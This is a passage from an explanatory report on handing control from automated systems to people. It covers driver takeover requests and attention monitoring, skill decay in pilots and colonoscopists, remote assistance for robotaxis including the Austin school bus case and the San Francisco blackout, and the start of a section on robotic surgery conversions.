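| First deliberate input from an attentive driver | Shows "You are driving, steering help ending" and fades the help over about eight seconds |
| End of the fade | Plays a different tone, shows "You are driving" and leaves every feature off until the driver switches it on |
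| No response after at least ten seconds | Shows "Car is stopping" and begins the minimum risk manoeuvre |

The request starts with two channels so that vibration can be added later. The four- and ten-second steps match UN Regulation 157. The two-minute notice is based on judgement, and the eight-second fade is a starting point for trials.

After a sudden fault, the car has to skip the early notice. If the fault affects the steering or the sensors that guide it, the car should also skip the fade and say "Steer now", because a driver who hears only "Take over" may expect help that the car can no longer give.

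## Keeping the person ready to take over

Even a well-designed takeover request fails if the person who receives it is asleep or no longer knows how to do the task. Lost attention and lost skill need different remedies because a driver can lose attention within minutes and recover it within seconds, while a pilot or doctor may lose a skill over months and need practice to get it back.

### How a car judges attention

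Driver monitoring usually relies on a camera facing the driver, often behind the steering wheel. Software finds the driver's eyes and estimates whether they are directed at the windscreen, a mirror or a phone in the driver's lap. The car gives a warning if the driver looks away from the areas that matter for driving for longer than a set limit. If the camera can't see the eyes, the software uses the position of the head, which is less precise because people can look down without moving their heads.

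Many cars also check for hands on the wheel, though this does not show where the driver is looking. The older method measures the slight resistance that hands add to the steering. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for Britain's transport department, describes drivers who fooled it by pressing a leg against the wheel or attaching a ball to it. Touch sensors in the rim are faster and harder to fool, and one manufacturer gives a detection time of under half a second.

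Neither method can detect what a driver is thinking about. Drivers absorbed in a phone call or a daydream tend to stare straight ahead and check the edges of the scene less often. A monitor that only measures time spent looking at the road could therefore rate a preoccupied driver as more attentive than one who keeps checking the mirrors. Carsten and colleagues found no system on the market that could identify this kind of distraction as it happened. Sunglasses, strong sunlight and steering wheels that block the view also interfere with cameras.

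### What other activities do to a takeover

Some activities delay a takeover more than others. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies activities by their demands on the eyes, ears, hands and mind. Activities that occupied the eyes and mind, such as reading from a fixed screen, lengthened takeover time. Those that also occupied the hands, such as typing on a phone, lengthened it more. Most of the seven other factors it examined had no significant effect.

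For a Level 3 car, this favours a film on the built-in screen over a game on a phone. Another reason is that UN Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend entertainment on its own displays when it issues a takeover request, and the car cannot suspend a game on a phone.

Activities that occupy only the mind have less obvious effects. In the simulator experiment by Azimi and colleagues, 38 drivers each took over six times, facing two hazards (a pedestrian and a crashed car) under three mental loads (no extra task, a conversation and a memory task). With no extra task, they took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the crashed car. In the pedestrian scenario, the manoeuvre was 0.4 seconds shorter with conversation and 0.1 seconds longer with the memory task, but neither difference was statistically significant.

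These figures measure the length of the manoeuvre, not takeover time, so they cannot show whether a conversation delays the first response. They are also too imprecise to rule out conversation adding as much as two seconds. The pedestrian always appeared earlier in the session than the crashed car, so practice may explain part of the difference between the hazards.

Brief rises in skin conductance usually become more frequent with mental effort. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the drivers' rate fell from about 4.9 per trial with no extra task to 3.0 during conversation and 2.0 during the memory task. Drivers also rated the memory task as less demanding than having nothing to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare emergency is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the extra task to watch the road. A monitor that treated frequent skin responses as a sign of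 distraction would have flagged the drivers with no extra task.

Azimi and colleagues propose that a light, structured task might keep drivers more alert than passive watching does. The idea is reasonable to test, but the extra tasks in their experiment did not clearly improve takeovers.

### Rules for drivers who must supervise

A Level 2 driver may have to act without any request, so regulators limit how long the driver can look away. The main international rule is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle standards for Europe and several other countries. The table compares its original limits with those in Regulation 79, an older rule on steering. All times are maximums, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

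| Rule | First warning | Stronger warning | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, hands off | 15 s | 30 s | Steering assistance ends at 60 s |
| Regulation 171, hands off | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 15 s, or 20 s | The car begins a safe stop at 25 s, or 30 s |
| Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s, then an instruction to take control at 13 s | The car begins a safe stop at 18 s |

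At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres before the first eyes-off warning and 650 metres before it has to begin stopping.

The driver can restart the eyes-off timer by looking back at the road for a "sufficient duration", which may be as short as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 seconds would spend 96% of the time looking away without ever reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances away but lets them choose how, so anyone assessing a system should test this pattern.

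In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) argued that the five-second limit was too long and should ideally be two seconds. He works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. His main evidence was a 2006 study of everyday driving, in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

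That study measured the risk in ordinary driving. A car that keeps its own lane gives a distracted driver more margin, at least until it makes a mistake. A two-second limit would also produce many more warnings, and a supplier told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found it annoying. The researchers preferred three seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres. This looks like a fair compromise, because a Level 2 driver has to notice silent failures and five seconds is a long time for one to go unnoticed.

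A separate EU rule requires distraction warnings in all new cars (Shu, July 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). At speeds above 50 km/h, drivers can normally look away for 3.5 seconds before the car warns them. Between 20 and 50 km/h they get six seconds, which Mütze considered absurd on streets full of cyclists and children. The car only has to detect long looks towards the lap or feet, whereas Regulation 171 also counts a long look at the dashboard as distraction.

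### The 2026 extension

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed an extension to Regulation 171 that would let a Level 2 car overtake without asking the driver to confirm. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but would have to keep them on elsewhere, including in cities. The car would check that the driver was looking ahead.

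ETSC objects that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and would remain fully responsible even with only a split second to intervene. It also argues that drivers can look at the road without thinking about it. This last point is hard to dispute, because Regulation 171 itself acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Keeping hands on the wheel would not solve that problem, though it might make drivers less likely to pick up a phone.

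Norway's delegate welcomed the extension's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that its other changes might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The working party sent the draft forward for a vote in June. A separate proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars skip prompts to put hands on the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

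The next dispute concerns Tesla. In April, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that an EU committee could soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, whereas the UN extension limits it to motorways. The committee may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Whether supervising keeps drivers engaged

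Studies of real use give good reason to doubt that drivers supervise Level 2 systems as instructed. Supporters of Level 2 in the car industry assume such supervision when they argue that Level 2 is safer than Level 3 because the driver stays engaged and can act at once.

Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers who had used these systems before were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. In another 2021 study, Reagan and colleagues found that the longer people used Volvo's Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. Familiarity seems to make the problem worse, so a short trial with new users would underestimate it.

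Yang and colleagues (2021), whose work Carsten's team reviewed, tested how secondary tasks such as choosing music affect takeovers. Drivers on a test track used Tesla's Autopilot with their hands off the wheel, contrary to its instructions. The tasks did not change the average takeover time, but they lengthened the slow responses, measured at the 85th percentile. Three times, a participant failed to respond.

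After someone filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked the road safety regulator in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring worked (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films don't show how common this is, because we don't know how many drivers stayed awake, but they suggest that monitoring can miss even sleeping drivers.

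The design of the system may affect how attentive drivers stay. In an American survey by Mueller and colleagues (2022), 38% of people using Nissan's ProPilot Assist had never received an inattention warning, compared with 16% for Autopilot and 10% for General Motors' hands-off Super Cruise. With ProPilot, the driver is meant to keep steering while the system adds its own force to the wheel. Sharing the steering may keep people more attentive, but the cars also use different monitors, and a stricter monitor warns the same driver more often. The three systems may also attract different kinds of people.

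A Level 2 driver probably still knows more about the traffic than a Level 3 user watching a film, but the Level 2 car depends far more on what its driver knows. The studies are mostly American, and Carsten and colleagues caution that British drivers do fewer other things while driving. Crash records are a more direct test, and in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported two studies of Nissan and BMW cars that found no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. The industry's argument is therefore unproven, and it is weakest for drivers who have grown used to hands-off systems.

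### Checking a fallback user

A Level 3 user is allowed to look away from the road, so the car has to monitor whether they could respond to a takeover request instead of enforcing a five-second gaze limit. Regulation 157 requires at least two separate signs that they could, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the previous 30 seconds. Someone watching a film can easily meet this test while knowing nothing about the traffic, so the car also has to check where they look during the handover.

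The broader UN rules on automated driving, now numbered Regulation 185, include a gaze provision for fallback users. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), governments adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. A draft of the provision referred to "a driving task relevant area". An April proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have changed "a" to "the" and defined the area as a set of zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The user might need to look at one zone or several, depending on the system and the situation.

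The change of article matters because a single glance at a mirror could satisfy the first version. Including the instrument display is more questionable. A person may need to read the takeover request there, but they learn nothing about the road from it, and Regulation 171 excludes the dashboard for supervising drivers. A sensible test would always require the person to look through the windscreen, and also in the relevant mirror if they may have to change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs lists the fallback requirements among the parts that changed shortly before adoption, so manufacturers should not design to the draft.

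The FIA warns that drivers can mistake advanced hands-free systems for self-driving ones, a form of mode confusion that is more likely in a car offering both.

### Skills that fade

A person can be fully alert and still take over badly because they are out of practice. Pilots provide some of the best evidence, since airlines have used extensive automation for decades and can test crews in realistic simulators.

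In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Performance on these tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

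The experiment did not test the pilots before they had spent years flying with automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. But its distinction between manual and mental skills fits wider research. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of people who had stopped practising various tasks and found that physical skills decayed less than cognitive ones.

Manual skill can fade as well. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two results are compatible if long-haul pilots become less precise but still fly well enough to pass an examiner's check. The loss would then matter most when a failure leaves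 little room for error.

The evidence on doctors is newer and weaker. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the video during bowel examinations. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the centres introduced the AI.

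| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI exposure caused it, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000.

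The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose by 74% between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly. Deskilling also doesn't easily explain the last row of the table, which shows that detection with AI was lower than before AI arrived, although such tools usually increase it. Either the doctors had become so much worse at searching that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

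Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to point something out. The study cannot show which happened. A habit might disappear after a few days of working without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining.

### What practice can do

The simplest remedy is regular manual practice during normal work. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage hand flying in suitable conditions. The long-haul results support this, though they are only correlations. The results from Casner's pilots suggest that switching off the autopilot is not enough, because a pilot who flies by hand with the map and guidance displays on gets little practice at navigating or diagnosing faults.

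A hospital could keep doctors in practice during normal work by scheduling days without AI, but they might miss more growths on those days. At the Polish centres, detection was 2.9 percentage points lower without AI than with it. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations in which the growths are already known. That would train them to spot growths, but not to move the instrument to bring hidden ones into view.

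Simulator drills let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to stage for real. Unpredictable drills helped pilots who practised engine and rudder failures, and drivers respond faster after one practice takeover. Nobody knows whether either benefit lasts for months.

Minimum hours or numbers of procedures are easy to enforce but do not measure skill. American airline pilots must complete three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but the autopilot can do most of the flying in between. British standards from 2016 set a minimum of 100 colonoscopies a year for each doctor, but a doctor could do all 100 with AI and get no practice without it. A useful minimum would count only unaided work, and would include a test because people forget at different rates.

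Car owners have no comparable requirement. Most still get practice at ordinary driving because their cars drive themselves only on some roads, but they rarely practise emergency manoeuvres at motorway speed. Requiring simulator sessions for every owner would be expensive, and until there is evidence that the benefit lasts, the money is better spent on making cars that can stop safely by themselves.

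### A study of how much is enough

None of this research shows how much practice a person needs. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to different amounts. For example, airline pilots could do zero, one or four additional sessions of manual flying a month for a year. Every three months, the automation would fail without warning in a simulator, and examiners who did not know each pilot's group would grade how well the pilot diagnosed the failure and flew the aircraft. The researchers would have to define an acceptable takeover in advance. The smallest amount of practice that kept nearly all pilots above that standard would be enough, even if more practice improved the average.

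The same design would work for colonoscopy, with doctors assigned to different numbers of unaided examinations and a further group that did not use AI at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820 examinations.

This assumes that every examination is independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be alike. If each doctor contributed 50 test examinations and the correlation between them were 0.02, the number needed would nearly double, to about 1,600 examinations or 33 doctors in each group. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many. Such a trial would be too large for a single hospital but feasible for a national screening programme.

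## Handing over to a remote operator

A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so when its software can't reliably determine what to do, the car has to contact someone in an office. That person may be on another continent and may have just been helping a different car. In remote assistance, they give advice or approval on a single decision, sometimes an important one, while the car's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, they do all the driving themselves, steering, braking and accelerating from where they sit.

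### How remote assistance works

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones form such an unusual pattern that its software can't tell which lane they close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car sends a question to a remote agent, who sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can rewind the video to see how the scene developed, then answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car checks the answer against its own sensor data and decides whether to act on it.

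Much of the public detail about this work comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's driverless lorries follow a remote operator's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo wrote that its cars keep working on a problem while they wait for an agent, and resolve the vast majority of requests before one answers. When an agent does answer, it takes "a matter of seconds", and the agent then returns to a pool that serves the whole fleet.

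Remote agents can strongly influence what a car does without driving it. At May Mobility, they can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane, and an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco made the wrong decision about moving after a collision, so that decision is a good one to give to a person who can look at the scene first.

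### Remote driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely in the ordinary sense. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator first tries everything else, such as changing the car's route or nudging it a short distance. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The car checks the quality of the connection and its own condition before accepting commands, then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h).

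Waymo has a narrower tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

These low speeds make sense because a remote driver sees the road with a slight delay, and their commands take time to reach the car. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 10 metres at 75 mph.

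### Slow connections and lost ones

The companies gave Markey's office very different figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent.

| Company | One-way delay | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure given | Advise |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, or 500 ms at worst | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Approve a plan or suggest a path |
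| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited guidance |
| Tesla | No figure given | Advise, nudge the car or drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Advise, or prompt a 2 mph move onto the shoulder |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Markey's office criticises Waymo because the delay to its overseas staff is two-thirds longer than to its American staff. In remote assistance, this difference is small compared with the time an agent may need to study a scene and answer. If that takes five seconds, the answer reaches the car 5.5 seconds after the cameras recorded the scene when the agent is abroad, and 5.3 seconds after when the agent is in America. A pedestrian could walk more than seven metres in either time, so the car has to check the advice against the current scene wherever the agent sits. The worst delays are a better reason for concern,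 because a connection that slows down unpredictably can leave an agent looking at an old picture without knowing it.

If the connection fails altogether, the companies generally rely on the car to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Waymo's cars look for somewhere to pull over, and Motional's come to a controlled stop. According to a Waymo help page, a car may also stop in the road if its system determines that this is safest.

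In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, says that a car is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way no human driver would. He wants the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety. Without one, a manufacturer can call almost any stop a safe fallback, even if it blocks a junction.

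### What the companies withheld

On 3 February 2026, Markey put 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None disclosed how often staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

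The objection to a raw count is fair, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which would leave out requests that needed no answer. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on the companies' staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the question is whether the car and the remote agent are acceptably safe together, not whether the agent "drives".

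The inquiry also found that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and reserves the most complex cases, such as collisions, for a team in the United States. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the sequence of events.

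Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

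The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, since the bus was stationary and its signals stayed on. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. They are examining similar incidents in Austin. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one of these, on 25 March. In December, a month before the agent's mistake, Waymo announced a recall to update its cars' software.

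The case shows a limit to the companies' assurance. A car's ability to reject bad advice protects people best against collisions it can predict, and much less against wrong answers to its own requests for help. If an agent proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But this car requested help with the bus because its software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

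A designer can allow for this by treating the two answers differently. A wrong "yes" only delays the car for a minute behind a bus, but a wrong "no" could kill a child. The car could require a second agent to confirm a "no", or stay stopped while its cameras still show something like a stop arm. The same logic applies to any question where one answer lets the car go ahead. These checks would give the agents more work, which is a serious drawback when many cars need help at once.

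### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases they also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) gave this account to California's Public Utilities Commission.

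| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to fail, and the cars cross dark junctions without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts sending some cars back to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots |
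| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops with unrelated causes, such as ordinary congestion. Some cars stopped more than once, and the figure of over 1,500 stalled cars in some summaries, including one by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is actually a count of stops. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

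Most of the cars coped with most of the junctions, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller power cuts.

Officials described the consequences at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the blackout began. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, disagreed with Waymo about the first hours of the blackout. She told the hearing that problems with the cars had started almost immediately.

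Both management and software contributed to the episode, although Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and not a software failure (Fortune, 2025). Waymo could have withdrawn its cars sooner, but a rule in the software made them wait at junctions for a remote operator. The rule and the number of staff were each reasonable on an ordinary day, but nobody had adjusted them for a day when a third of the city lost power.

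### Why the queue grew

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how requests for help are spread over time.

If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, which is an assumption because Waymo gives no exact figure, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, the fleet produces an average of 60 requests a minute and the agents are busy less than half the time. As long as the cars run into trouble independently, the total stays close to that average, and more than 85 requests would arrive in only about one minute in a thousand.

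Now suppose a blackout produces 1,500 requests in five minutes. That is what would happen if the 829 cars in the affected area each asked about once every three minutes. Requests arrive at 300 a minute and agents clear 140, so the queue grows by 160 a minute:

1,500 − (5 × 140) = 800 requests waiting after five minutes

800 ÷ 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes' wait for the last car.

About two-thirds of the cars would wait longer than two minutes. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because Waymo's 1,593 stops that day were spread over 11 hours. The result also depends heavily on how long each request takes.

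| Time per request | Cleared per minute | Waiting after five minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 280 | 100 | 21 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 800 | 5.7 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 1,150 | 16.4 minutes |

The figure of 70 agents probably overstates the true capacity, because they serve every city where Waymo operates, the total includes the specialists who handle collisions, and each agent can answer only the types of request they have trained for.

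Staffing based on averages fails here because the requests are correlated. Human drivers each decide for themselves how to react to a dark traffic light, and they react differently, but every Waymo runs similar software. An event that confuses one is therefore likely to confuse hundreds, and all of them depend on the same pool of people. Having four support centres protects Waymo if one loses power, but it doesn't help when the fleet needs more agents than the company has.

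Delays can also cause more delays, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may be robotaxis that then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the blackout. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until someone helps the one at the front of the jam.

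A worse emergency, such as an earthquake, could close roads and disable the mobile network at the same time. Cars would then need more help, but agents could reach fewer of them.

### Making the fleet less dependent

Waymo has since added an automatic alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and the company can now mark an area as having no power. Cars in that area no longer need to ask for confirmation at each dark junction (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

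This removes the cause of the December queue and is better than hiring hundreds of people to answer the same question. But it works only for an emergency that Waymo has already thought of. Also, if a fleet-wide instruction is wrong, every car that receives it makes the same mistake.

Other measures do not depend on predicting the emergency. Zoox monitors its staff's workload and makes fewer cars available when it is too high. That limits new trips but doesn't help cars already on the road, so a company also needs a rule for those. For example, a car that has waited 30 seconds for an agent could look for somewhere to pull over, if it can do so safely. A shortage of agents would then still delay passengers, but far fewer junctions would be blocked.

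### Who moves a stalled car

When remote staff cannot solve a problem, someone has to go to the car, and the first person there is often a firefighter or police officer. During the blackout, San Francisco's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll told the hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" service, which could delay their response to life-threatening calls. Waymo accepted responsibility for the poor communication and agreed that the city relies too much on first responders to move the company's cars.

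A handover to a police officer can work when only one car needs help. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked a street in Austin that emergency crews needed after a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. The whole episode was quick, lasting under three minutes according to Waymo, but it took up an officer's time at the scene of the shooting.

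### Rules for remote staff

California has the most detailed rules in the United States. Regulations adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can also order companies to keep their cars out of an area. A state law that took effect in July requires a remote operator to be able to immobilise a car or let an emergency official move it.

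Companies must also report each "immobilization", including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines the term to cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. About 1,530 of the 1,593 blackout stops would not count under this definition because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission separately counts any stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

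A proposed California law would go much further. The April 2026 version of *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) would require remote staff to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. Companies would need at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. They would have five minutes to move a drivable car that was blocking a lane, and 30 minutes if the car needed a crew or a tow truck. A technician would have to reach an accident within ten minutes. The industry called this requirement infeasible, pointing out that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits.

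If the staffing rule applied to Waymo's whole fleet, the company would need 1,000 agents on duty instead of 70. They could handle 2,000 half-minute requests a minute, far more than the blackout example requires. On an ordinary day, nearly all of them would have nothing to do, and people are poor at staying alert in such jobs. A rule that set a maximum waiting time, even during a surge, would address the danger more directly and let a company choose whether to hire staff, run fewer cars or improve its software.

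Regulators need a way to test whether companies comply with such a rule before the next blackout. Smart Cities Dive reported that Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, have proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

The federal government has no standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill. Concern about overseas staff, at least, crosses party lines. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, sent a letter asking the Transportation Department to investigate them (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026).

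### What a safe workload would look like

Regulators have little evidence to base such standards on. Markey's office found no research that identifies how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure is for remote driving, where the operator has to react continuously, so it is a poor guide to remote assistance, which consists of answering questions.

The companies also disagree about how long an agent can work well. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work for under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo lets its agents log out whenever they are tired, and judges them on both speed and accuracy. An agent under time pressure may answer before understanding the scene, especially when many requests arrive at once. Remote agents have only a few seconds to take in each new street, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge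 described came in early to get a feel for the process.

A company could measure this without putting anyone at risk. Trained agents would answer questions about recorded scenes with known answers, including some like the school bus in Austin. Researchers would vary the number of requests an hour, the delay and the time since the last break, and count the wrong answers that would have sent a car into danger. To show with 95% confidence that such mistakes happen less than once in 1,000 answers, they would need about 3,000 answers with no such mistake. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours for each combination of conditions, which ten agents could finish in half a day.

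## Handing a robotic operation back to the surgical team

A surgeon who operates with a robot usually sits a few metres from the patient, whereas a Waymo agent may be on a different continent from the car. The surgeon watches video from inside the body and moves a pair of hand controllers. Robotic arms copy these movements with long instruments that enter the body through small tubes called ports. According to *Surgery 4.0*, most of what people call robotic surgery is remote manipulation of this kind, with the surgeon in control throughout. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.15 million operations in 2025 with one such system, the da Vinci.

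A handover today therefore usually happens when the robot fails and people at the bedside take over by hand. The surgeon has been performing the operation and already knows the anatomy and the step in progress, so the out-of-the-loop problem hardly arises. The difficulty is physical, because the robot stands between the team and the patient, its instruments may be gripping tissue, and the surgeon at the console is not wearing a sterile gown or gloves.

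### An emergency conversion, step by step

Conversion means abandoning the robot and finishing the operation by hand, through open or ordinary keyhole surgery. The robot might fail while one of its instruments is pressing on a bleeding vessel.

| Step | What the team does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and freeze | The arms stop, and the team reads the error message | An instrument may still be gripping tissue |
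| Restart or abandon | The surgeon decides whether the patient can wait | Bleeding continues during the restart |
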